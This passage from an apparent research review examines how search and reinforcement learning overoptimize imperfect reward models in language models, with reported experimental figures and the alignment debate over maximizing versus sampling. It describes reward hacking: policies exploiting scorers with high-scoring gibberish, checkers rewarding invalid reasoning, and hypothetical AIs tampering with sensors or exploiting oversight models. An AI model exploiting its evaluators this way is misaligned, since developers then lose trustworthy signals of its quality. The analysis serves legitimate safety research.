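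A large K^T factor is evidently not harmful in itself. For this form of beam search, the factor is N × M^(T−1). With M = 4 and solutions of ten steps (a guess), it is about a million at the smallest budget, compared with 256 for best-of-256. Yet beam search had its clearest advantage at the smallest budgets. Snell and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, so their results don't show whether best-of-n would have declined in the same way after moving equally far from the base model.

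Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget. The researchers suggest that the strongest optimizer exploits the reward model most, but they also attribute the result to lookahead search producing fewer solutions. Looking ahead three steps makes each solution count as four, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 solutions. The result is therefore weak evidence that better search makes overoptimization worse.

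### When the search throws away good solutions

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a similar reversal in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using a different measure. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct, without choosing among them. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH, and let beam search return up to 32 solutions. At each step, the base model generated eight candidates for each survivor.

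They used two kinds of scorer. One estimates the chance that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and the other judges whether the latest step is correct. The table shows beam search's lead over independent sampling, in percentage points, on MATH problems with DeepSeekMath.

| Difficulty | Chance-of-success scorer, 1 solution | Same scorer, 32 solutions | Step-correctness scorer, 1 solution | Same scorer, 32 solutions |
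|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison matches the number of finished solutions, so beam search generated roughly eight times as much text and still did worse. Generating more candidates per step while still keeping eight didn't help either, and in some settings it lowered the share of problems solved.

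To find out why, Yu, Li and Wang had the base model finish each partial solution several times, and called it valid if any attempt reached the correct answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failures with the first scorer happened because the program had discarded every valid partial solution at some step. In the remaining failures, the base model had not written a valid one. They also tested the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had a valid candidate, but the scorer picked one only slightly more often, or less often.

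If the scorer wrongly ranks all the good beginnings below the bad ones, beam search discards the good ones and can't recover them later. In independent sampling, a poor solution doesn't stop a good one from being completed. The losses were also larger with the step-correctness scorer, as one would expect if many correct steps don't lead to a solution. But the two scorers were trained on different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

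These results are weaker evidence of overoptimization than they may seem. A problem counts as solved if any solution is correct, which favors variety, and beam search reduces variety even with a good scorer because the candidates it keeps often share a beginning. This may also be why the losses here grow with difficulty, while Snell and colleagues saw declines on easy problems. Thirty-two independent samples often include a correct solution to a hard problem, but a user who needs one answer would still have to choose among them and may miss it.

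When Yu, Li and Wang left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the chance-of-success scorer's deficit on those problems at 32 solutions rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The other scorer's deficit barely changed, from 37.8 to 39.1. The first result is consistent with extremal Goodhart, but leaving out the problems also changed the model that wrote the solutions.

### The scorer decides whether width helps

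In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) offer a formula for how wide a beam should be. They assume that one candidate is correct and the other n − 1 are not, that the correct one is better by an amount Δ, and that each score includes independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the incorrect candidates then exceeds their average by roughly

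σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

This equals the quality gap Δ when

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

If the gap equals the noise, the limit is between two and three candidates. The limit rises to 16 when the gap is 2.33 times the noise and to about 91 when the gap is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that search beyond this limit is expected to make results worse, but their assumptions don't imply this. With 16 candidates and a gap of 2.33 times the noise, exactly at the limit, the top-scoring candidate is still the correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. In this model, selecting by score beats random choice at any n, so the noise makes selection less effective but not harmful, as with regressional Goodhart. Results would get worse only with some other factor, such as the wider spread of scores among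 incorrect answers discussed earlier.

The experiment is informative even without the formula. It tested beam search with three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width k, the program kept k partial solutions and the base model wrote k continuations of each. The program used one of two scorers to choose which solutions to keep. One was a process reward model trained on mathematical solutions. The other was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. With perplexity, each base model scored its own text, and the program kept the most predictable versions.

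| Model and scorer | Accuracy at width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral 7B, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
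| Mistral 7B, process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With the process reward model, all three models did best at width 4, the greatest tested. This is good evidence that maximizing at every step doesn't always ruin the result, because over ten steps width 4 already allows a string's probability to rise more than a millionfold. Running one subject once at that width took about a week on one graphics processor, so the researchers didn't test larger widths, where they predict a decline.

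The perplexity results bear on whether improbable text causes the failures. The program selected text that was likely under the base model, rather than gibberish, and accuracy still didn't improve. Accuracy appears to have fallen for two models, by 5.4 and 3.9 points, although both declines are less than twice their standard errors. Keeping the search close to text with high probability under the base model therefore doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

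Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions, where accuracy fell from 63.0% at width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In 25 cases where only the single sample was right, the wrong answer from the wider search consistently had the better perplexity score. This is limited evidence, because a search that selects for a score will nearly always return better scores. Stronger evidence is that in 44% of the selections, the top two candidates had scores within 0.1 of each other. The scores therefore gave little basis for choosing between them, which limited what a wider search could add.

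### Sampling instead of maximizing

If taking the maximum causes the trouble, a method that uses the same scores without maximizing them should do better. Faria and Smith (2025) tested such a method, QAlign, in *Sample, Don't Search*. It aims to draw responses from the distribution

target probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

where a smaller β gives the reward more influence. The program starts with a response from the base model, picks a random position in it and has the base model rewrite everything from there on. If the new version has a sufficiently higher reward, the program accepts it. Otherwise it accepts it only with some probability, which falls as the loss of reward grows and also depends slightly on the lengths of the two versions. After enough repetitions, the responses follow the target distribution.

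On GSM8K, with a reward model trained for the task and up to 4,096 solutions per problem, best-of-n led at first but then got worse, while QAlign kept improving. Faria and Smith then used Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model, with a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 solutions per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, best-of-n scored 53.5% and QAlign scored 67.1%.

Much of this gap comes from how each method chooses its final answer rather than how it draws its samples. QAlign takes a majority vote, while best-of-n uses the single response with the highest score. A majority vote among ordinary samples, with no reward model, scored 62.3%, which accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. (For open-ended answers, where voting makes no sense, Faria and Smith chose the response that overlapped most with the others.) So the experiment shows that relying on the single highest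 score works poorly with this reward model, but the choice between sampling and searching explains less of the gap.

A vote that weights ordinary samples by e^(reward/β) scored only 59.2%, although it aims at the same target distribution as QAlign. With exponential weights, a few high-reward samples can get most of the vote, so at a finite budget this method may behave rather like best-of-n.

QAlign also keeps β fixed as the budget grows. More computation brings its samples closer to the same target, whereas a larger n increases the selection pressure in best-of-n. Faria and Smith derive a rough equivalence, assuming among other things that rewards are close to normally distributed. By their formula, best-of-16 corresponds to a β of about 0.62 standard deviations of the reward, and best-of-4,096 to about 0.28. Lowering β toward zero in QAlign would also concentrate the target on the highest-scoring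 response. QAlign may therefore improve steadily because its selection pressure is fixed, and a best-of-n user who stopped at a moderate n would get some of the same benefit.

QAlign scores only whole responses. Rohatgi and colleagues study step-by-step sampling and show that errors can build up even when nothing is maximized. In one of their examples, a response is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and every string without a *c* is equally good. If the scorer overrates partial strings that end in *a* by 10%, a program that samples each letter in proportion to its score writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The excess is too small to notice in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 would have about 5,238 *a*'s, almost five standard deviations too many.

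Maximizing makes the same small error far worse. A program that draws four letters at random from the three available at each step and keeps the highest scorer will choose "a" about 80% of the time. If it considers all three letters, it will write only a's. The size of the error doesn't matter, because a letter with any advantage wins every comparison. Similarly, search with a scorer slightly biased toward restatements may produce a page of them. In the letter example, a string of a's is as good as any other, so the true reward doesn't fall, but the output loses its variety.

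Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method, VGB, that can also go backward. At each step, it either adds a token, with a probability that depends on the base model and the score, or deletes the last one. They prove that errors in the partial scores no longer build up with length if the program can check finished responses exactly and the partial scores are always within a constant factor of the truth. VGB needs more computation, which grows with at least the square of the length.

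One of their experiments produces awkward text without any maximization. They had a small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) write 32 tokens of English without the letter e. The standard method bans every token containing an e and samples from the rest. But a sentence can reach a point where every natural continuation needs an e, and the program then has to take an unlikely token. VGB can back out of such a dead end. Over a broad range of settings, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than the standard method's, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

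Step-by-step search can therefore fail by committing to early steps as well as by maximizing. Early commitment did damage both in this experiment and in the beam searches that discarded every valid solution. Backtracking addresses this problem, but the guarantee for VGB assumes that the final reward is correct. If that reward comes from a flawed model, VGB will sample accurately from a distribution that gives too much weight to overrated answers.

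## Training on the reward, and what trained systems do

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, which the searches described so far left unchanged, except in the gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. A reward model or a checking program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy then writes the next responses. After hundreds of updates, it may write text that the original model would almost never have produced.

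### Selection that compounds

In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the result is positive and lowers it if the result is negative. Each update is a mild form of selection among eight samples, but the next update starts from the policy it produced.

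Suppose a policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 40, and the reward model always scores longer answers higher. If each update raises the average by four words, a tenth of a standard deviation, the average reaches 1,000 words after 200 updates. Under the original policy, an answer that long is 20 standard deviations above the mean. If lengths are normally distributed, best-of-n would need about 10^88 samples to find one. Training doesn't need to sample such rare answers, because each update reinforces answers only slightly longer than the policy's current average.

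The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is half the squared distance between their means, with distance measured in standard deviations. In this example it is t²/200 after t updates, or 0.5 nats after ten updates, 50 after a hundred and 200 after two hundred. Gao and colleagues also found that in real training without a KL penalty, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. For best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n.

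Training can reinforce only what the policy writes, however. With 64 prompts per update and eight answers to each, as in the gibberish experiment, a pattern that appears once in a billion answers would turn up about once in two million updates. The policy has to reach such text through intermediate changes that each raise the reward, or as a side effect of other changes. High-scoring gibberish that the policy can't reach in either way can stay undiscovered no matter how long training runs.

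### What a KL penalty allows

Developers often penalize the policy for moving away from the base model. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer on

score − β × log(policy probability / base probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence. Besides keeping the summaries close to the reward model's training data, they wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output.

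The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

optimal probability = base probability × e^(score/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, replace the score in the objective with β × log(optimal probability × Z / base probability), which is the same quantity rearranged. The base probabilities cancel, and the average for any policy comes to

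β log Z − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the optimum)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the optimal distribution. QAlign samples from this same distribution without changing any weights.

An exponential is always positive and, for a finite score, finite. A string with zero probability under the base model therefore keeps zero probability, and every other string keeps some, so the optimum has exactly the base model's support. Without truncation, that rules out very little. What matters is how β trades score against probability. One string becomes more likely than another when its lead in score, divided by β, exceeds its deficit in log-probability, so

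β must be below (lead in score) / (deficit in nats)

The trained gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model, and its answers could run to 2,048 tokens. If it is 10 nats per token less probable than ordinary text, roughly as expected for random tokens, a full-length answer has a deficit of 20,480 nats. The gibberish then outscores an ordinary answer after the penalty only if β is below 26/20,480, or about 0.0013. At β = 0.01, the 26-point lead offsets only 2,600 nats, about an eighth of the deficit. If the gibberish is repetitive enough that the deficit is only one nat per token, the limit rises to about 0.013.

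Shorter defects need far less. The first three rows of the table use the made-up weaknesses from the theory section, with the total probability of each kind of string converted to nats.

| What earns the high score | Deficit | β needed with a 1-point lead | β needed with a 26-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stray token at the end | 11.5 nats | 0.087 | 2.3 |
| Three stray tokens at the end | 27.6 nats | 0.036 | 0.94 |
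| Twenty stray tokens | 138 nats | 0.0072 | 0.19 |
| 2,048 tokens at 10 nats each | 20,480 nats | 0.00005 | 0.0013 |

Among reward-model defects that give the same lead in score, weakening the penalty first lets in those that occur in nearly normal text, as raising n does for best-of-n. Language models used as judges have such defects. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a word such as "Solution", or even a single colon, earned high scores for answers of any quality.

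The KL-penalized optimum depends on how far apart the reward scores are, whereas best-of-n uses only their ranking. A large enough lead in reward can outweigh any deficit in probability under the reference model, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A developer can also weaken the penalty without changing β, by resetting the reference model. ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training on reasoning problems, does this periodically, so the penalty measures distance from a recent policy rather than the original model. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages would multiply the base probability by e^(score/β) twice, equivalent to one stage with β/2. With β = 0.1, seventy-nine stages would lower the effective β to 0.0013, the value in the worked case. Real training stops well short of the optimum at each stage, so this is an upper limit on the effect of resets.

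### Why KL doesn't compare methods

Gao and colleagues trained policies against the same kind of proxy reward models that they had used for best-of-n, mostly without a KL penalty, and again measured quality with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, but along a different curve:

R = d(α − b log d), where d = √KL

Here α and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at log d = α/b − 1. It falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's d, or 7.4 times its KL, compared with four times the peak's KL for best-of-n. The formula is only a fit, and Gao and colleagues think it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

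Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in proxy reward, and both the improvement and the later decline took more KL. A trained policy at 10 nats, for example, may therefore have exploited the reward model much less than best-of-n has at the same KL. This is partly because training can change the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, such as a preference for one synonym over another. These changes add to the KL without affecting either score. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can greatly affect behavior while adding little KL.

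When Gao and colleagues instead compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. So their experiment gives no reason to think that training is always the worse way to use an imperfect reward model, even though the trained model ends up much further from the base model.

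In their experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Summaries trained too hard

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less, while the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

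One of these policies had a KL of about 250 nats. By the standard formula, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to move that far. The policy's own log-probabilities can't be above zero, so its summaries must have had an average log-probability of −250 nats or lower under the original summarizer. An ordinary 48-token summary would be at about −110, at the 2.3 nats per token assumed earlier. The overoptimized text was therefore very unusual for a summary, but not necessarily gibberish, because clipped phrases, slang and misspellings can also lower the log-probability by several nats per token and remain readable.

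With a suitable penalty, training improved the text. Labelers rated the final summaries above the original summarizer's for coherence, accuracy and coverage. The larger trained model got a perfect overall rating 45% of the time, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. Among summaries from the trained models, log-probability under the original summarizer predicted people's preferences no better than chance, while the reward models were right 62% of the time. A model can therefore move away from the base model's usual output and write better text, at least over a moderate distance.

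### Does training reach new solutions?

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at producing solutions it could already find. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

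*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes correct reasoning easier to sample but narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

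They concede that even drawing tokens at random would reach a correct solution with an astronomically large k, so checking whether a solution has nonzero probability can't settle the dispute for untruncated models. But they sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. If training makes an excluded token likely enough to pass the cutoff, the trained sampler can write strings that the base sampler can't write at any k.

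*The Invisible Leash?*, by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), compares which problems a trained model and its base model solve within a fixed number of samples. On 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question, the second version of a ProRL-trained model solved 48 that its base model missed and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Four of ProRL's eight authors also co-wrote this paper. Wu and colleagues' results for the first version on three of the tasks show how much the comparison depends on the number of samples.

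| Task | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base, largest budget | Trained, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard graph coloring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the dice problems, the trained model solved everything within 32 attempts, while the base model solved only 10%. That many attempts is too few to show that training created a new ability. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, but more attempts might still close the gap. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is below about one in 2,700.

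The losses are harder to explain than the gains. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that if training reached this optimum separately for each question, the chance of solving a question could never fall. So the 175 losses must come from how training works in practice or from chance in the sampling, though chance alone is unlikely to produce so many more losses than gains. One plausible cause is that the model uses the same weights for all questions, so an update that helps with some can hurt others.

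ProRL originally claimed that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide controlled evidence for something similar in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules, in which each step replaces a string of letters with a single letter or the reverse. The task was to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, which had 16 problems each, in 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it solved many of them within 16 attempts.

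It managed this by learning shortcuts. Early in training it applied one rule at a time, and later it saved tokens by combining several rules into a single step. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved problems beyond its token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. With a higher token limit, the original model might have solved some of these problems without shortcuts.

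Two other papers attribute more of the gains from reinforcement learning to abilities the model already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models taught only forward reasoning plateaued at about 60% on harder problems, and models taught only backward reasoning at about 50%. Reinforcement learning did better when earlier training had taught the model both strategies. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but the problems were fairly easy for it, with a 23.5% success rate per attempt, so they are weak evidence about problems at the edge of its ability. In another experiment in the paper, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient scoring meant to exclude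 gains from better formatting.

These findings are compatible if training assembles solutions from parts. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It solves the problem once in ten billion attempts, so no sample of realistic size would contain a solution. If training on easier problems, which need only one or two of these steps, raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the ten-step problem in 35% of attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues give a similar account, in which the base model provides the ingredients and training builds the procedure. Whether the result counts as new depends on whether one considers the individual steps or the whole solution.

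### What trained models write

If training can reach such improbable solutions, it could also produce reasoning that people can't follow. Wu and colleagues measured several properties of models' text before and after training on checkable answers. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Entropy per token, nats | Entropy of final answers, nats |
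|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 10,422 → 6,479 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason, 7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 7,745 → 6,995 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DAPO, 32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1,426 → 4,989 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

In all three cases, the final answers became less varied. Length and entropy per token moved in different directions, so training had no uniform effect on the reasoning. None of these figures measures readability. A model that wrote in a private shorthand could still have a low entropy per token, because its text could be very predictable to the model itself.

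A better test is whether the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's text. Yue and colleagues ran such a test and report that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range. Wu and colleagues did roughly the reverse, measuring how well the ProRL model predicted other systems' reasoning. On competition problems that neither it nor its base model could solve, its perplexity on reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4 was 14.91, up from 8.76 before training. The model had moved away from Claude's way of writing out a solution, but this doesn't mean its own writing became harder for people to read.

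Reasoning can become harder to follow even when the reward has no flaw. In the artificial language, the combined steps are valid but would puzzle a reader who knew only the basic rules. The model learned them because it had too few tokens to write out every step. Strange-looking reasoning therefore does not by itself show that a model is exploiting its scorer.

Readable reasoning doesn't rule out exploitation either, because a program that checks only the final answer also rewards bad arguments that happen to reach the correct one. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For two of the 25 problems the trained model had solved, none of its solutions contained valid reasoning. The same was true for one of the 25 the base model had solved. These invalid solutions were coherent text, but there were far too few of them to show that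 training made them more common.

Abdulsalam and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using the artificial language. The reward did not penalize invalid steps if the solution had the right format and ended in the right letter. They trained one model by reinforcement learning and another to imitate its own successful solutions, using the same problems and reward. The imitating model learned many invalid steps because it copied everything in those solutions. The reinforcement-learning model also learned from its failures, where invalid steps were more common, and wrote far fewer of them. How much a model exploits a flawed checker can thus depend on the training method as well as the flaw. The comparisons of ProRL, AceReason and DAPO with their base models can't separate such causes, because each recipe changed several things at once.

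## The argument over whether sampling differs in kind from maximization

Researchers who worry about advanced AI were debating maximization years before anyone trained a language model to write high-scoring gibberish. Their examples involve systems that choose plans and carry them out, so a mistake can do much more harm than a bad summary. Some argue that sampling from ordinary behavior is fundamentally different from searching for the highest score anywhere. Others argue that both have the same problem, and that it only takes longer to appear with sampling.

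### Why the highest scorer tends to be strange

In *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that for most goals people might write down or teach to an AI, the highest-scoring option is an extreme one that people would find weird. His main example is computer scientist Bill Hibbard's early suggestion to give AI systems the goal of making people smile and train them on pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces.

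If the score counts faces and the material is limited, making the faces smaller raises the score. Shrinking each face to a thousandth of its width allows a billion times as many, so the highest count comes from the smallest object that still passes as a smiling face. Size isn't part of the score, but reducing it frees material for more faces. According to the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes.

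Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ambiguity. Many things count as a smiling face, and a system that chose one at random might return an odd one, but maximizing is worse because it leads to the odd ones systematically. Reward models also leave features unconstrained. Labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts never had to decide whether fragments of computer code make a summary better.

Edge instantiation is a hypothesis, and a maximum doesn't have to lie at an extreme. If labelers dislike both very short and very long summaries, and the reward model has learned this, the best-scoring length is somewhere in the middle. Searches of real reward models give mixed evidence. Christian and colleagues got ungrammatical praise of love and Zhang and colleagues got gibberish, but neither group could show that it had found the highest-scoring string.

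Asking an AI to achieve less may not prevent extreme plans. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to fill a cauldron and floods the building, because its score rises with every bucket. The designer could instead give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. But if the AI maximizes its probability of success, flooding may raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, in which case the AI would still choose it. The designer could then tell the AI to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. Flooding also meets that standard, and the AI may still pick it if another part of its reasoning ranks plans, for instance by how little disk space they need.

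A quantilizer also accepts any plan above a threshold, but it draws the plans from a base distribution, so it rarely selects flooding if flooding is rare in that distribution. The source of the plans therefore matters more than the rule for accepting them.

### Sampled faces and maximized faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), questions whether learned goals would go so wrong. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If an AI's values left out boredom, for example, its ideal future might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose immediately looks wrong, but image models trained on photographs don't leave out noses. She shows eight generated faces that were not hand-picked, though she admits she once saw one made of neon green goo. She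 suggests that if an AI learns her values as well as image models learn faces, it may carry them out better than she does.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that AI-generated faces only show that AI can produce more examples of something it has seen. There are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from, so the obvious way to get it is to search for outputs that score well. With faces, that means searching for the image that a face detector scores highest, which they say is not a face.

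Experiments on image classifiers support them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made small random changes to images and kept the ones that raised a classifier's confidence. The classifier ended up more than 99% confident that some of the images showed familiar objects, although people saw only static or abstract patterns. As with the trained gibberish, the search didn't need gradients.

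Nguyen and colleagues later searched over the inputs to an image generator instead of over pixels, in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks* (2016). The generator turned each candidate into something resembling a photograph, and the highest-scoring images looked far more realistic than those from the pixel search. Both searches pushed the score as high as they could, so the realism came from the generator and not from weaker maximization. Lin and Zhang's results with text fit this pattern, because their gradient-guided search stayed useful as long as the base model wrote most of the answer.

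A generator helps only if the desired output resembles what it learned to produce. A generator trained on every kind of image except faces would probably not produce good faces, however much a face detector guided it. Huang and colleagues' measure of coverage captures the same limitation for text. This limitation matters for Grace's argument because people may want AI to produce things nobody has produced before, such as a cure for a disease.

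Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that some errors are harmless. If a score differs from true quality by at most ε for every possible option, choosing the highest scorer costs at most 2ε:

quality of winner ≥ score of winner − ε ≥ score of best option − ε ≥ quality of best option − 2ε

This guarantee holds however hard one searches, but it requires the error to be small everywhere, and reward models are far from meeting that condition. On the Llama-based reward model, gibberish scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers. If the gibberish is no better than those answers, ε must be at least 13 points, and the guarantee then allows a loss of 26. Grace's faces are evidence about familiar situations, where the errors that Jenner and Treutlein worry about are tiny. Those errors are enormous in a few other situations, as when an AI tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine.

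Sampling and maximizing can give different results even when the scores contain no error. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 10^−22, and a typical sequence has around 60 heads. Likewise, the most probable text under a language model may be a single word, or one word repeated over and over if the search corrects for length. So maximizing the base model's own probability would produce text unlike its samples. When Dalal and colleagues selected for predictable text in their beam searches, accuracy didn't improve.

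### Where the candidates come from

Suppose one writer wants to write a good summary, and another wants the highest possible score from a reward model. The first may use the reward model to choose among three drafts. The second has a reason to look for the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. Some alignment researchers argue that an AI built like the second writer will fail however good its scorer is, because a more capable AI will find more of the scorer's mistakes. They add that simpler goals don't help much, since a scorer for plans to make diamonds could be exploited in the same way as a scorer for human values. They therefore think designers should stop building systems that aim for a high evaluation, rather than rely on making the evaluation harder to fool.

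Even the first writer will overrate the draft she chooses, because of regressional Goodhart. If the errors are independent and normal, the overrating grows slowly with the number of drafts. The best of three equally good drafts is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and the best of a million by only 4.9. A writer who knows where the errors are can write a single draft that is overrated by much more.

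In best-of-n, the base model writes every candidate without any information about the reward model's errors, and the reward model scores them only at the end. In token-by-token search and reinforcement learning, the scores influence which candidates appear next. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organization FAR AI discusses helper models, such as reward models, that developers use to train or check a main system. FAR AI expects the main system to be more likely to exploit a helper that provides its training signal, and less likely to do so if it is optimizing for something largely independent of the helper's output.

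However, a developer can move from one procedure to the other in small steps. They could run best-of-16, train the base model on the winners, and repeat with the new model. Each round is ordinary best-of-n, but after many rounds this is a form of reinforcement learning. Step-level search is another intermediate case, because the scores decide which partial answers the base model continues. Many base models have also already been trained against reward models, so their answers may reflect errors that those reward models share with the one used to select among samples.

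### Learning to answer and searching for an answer

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, makes a related distinction, based on when a system does its optimizing. A direct optimizer takes a new problem x and searches for the answer y with the highest score:

y = the answer that maximizes r(x, y)

Chess programs that explore a tree of moves search for an answer to each new position. An amortized optimizer instead learns from many earlier problems and their solutions, then maps a new problem to an answer without searching. It is called "amortized" because the computation used for learning is spread over all later uses.

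Direct and amortized optimizers also respond differently to more computation. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring answer, even if it is very unlike its earlier answers, while an amortized optimizer perfectly models the solutions its training data would lead one to expect. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI. A better model of today's internet would more accurately imitate what people today would guess such a book contains. He concludes that amortized systems are likely to be much safer, provided their training data give little probability to dangerous behavior.

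A reader commenting on Millidge's post points out that choosing among samples with a reward model is direct optimization, because it searches anew for every prompt. Training a language model on the reward is the amortized version. The distinction therefore doesn't separate readable text from gibberish, since best-of-n gives readable text and is partly a direct optimizer, while the most extreme gibberish came from an amortized one. Readability depends on what the amortized model learned from. Millidge's safety argument applies to a model of human writing, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can turn it into a model of whatever scores well.

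Most practical systems combine the two. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use a learned model to suggest promising moves and then search among them, much as best-of-n searches among samples from a base model. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a follow-up by another writer, treats the two kinds of optimization as ends of a spectrum. Millidge considers whether training could create a direct optimizer inside an amortized one. He thinks this is hard within a single pass through a current network but possible across many tokens, since each token becomes input for the next. He already regarded step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of planning, and the ProRL model now writes thousands of tokens of it per problem. A model may therefore be searching as it writes, even if its text is only sampled.

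### What an exponential cost buys

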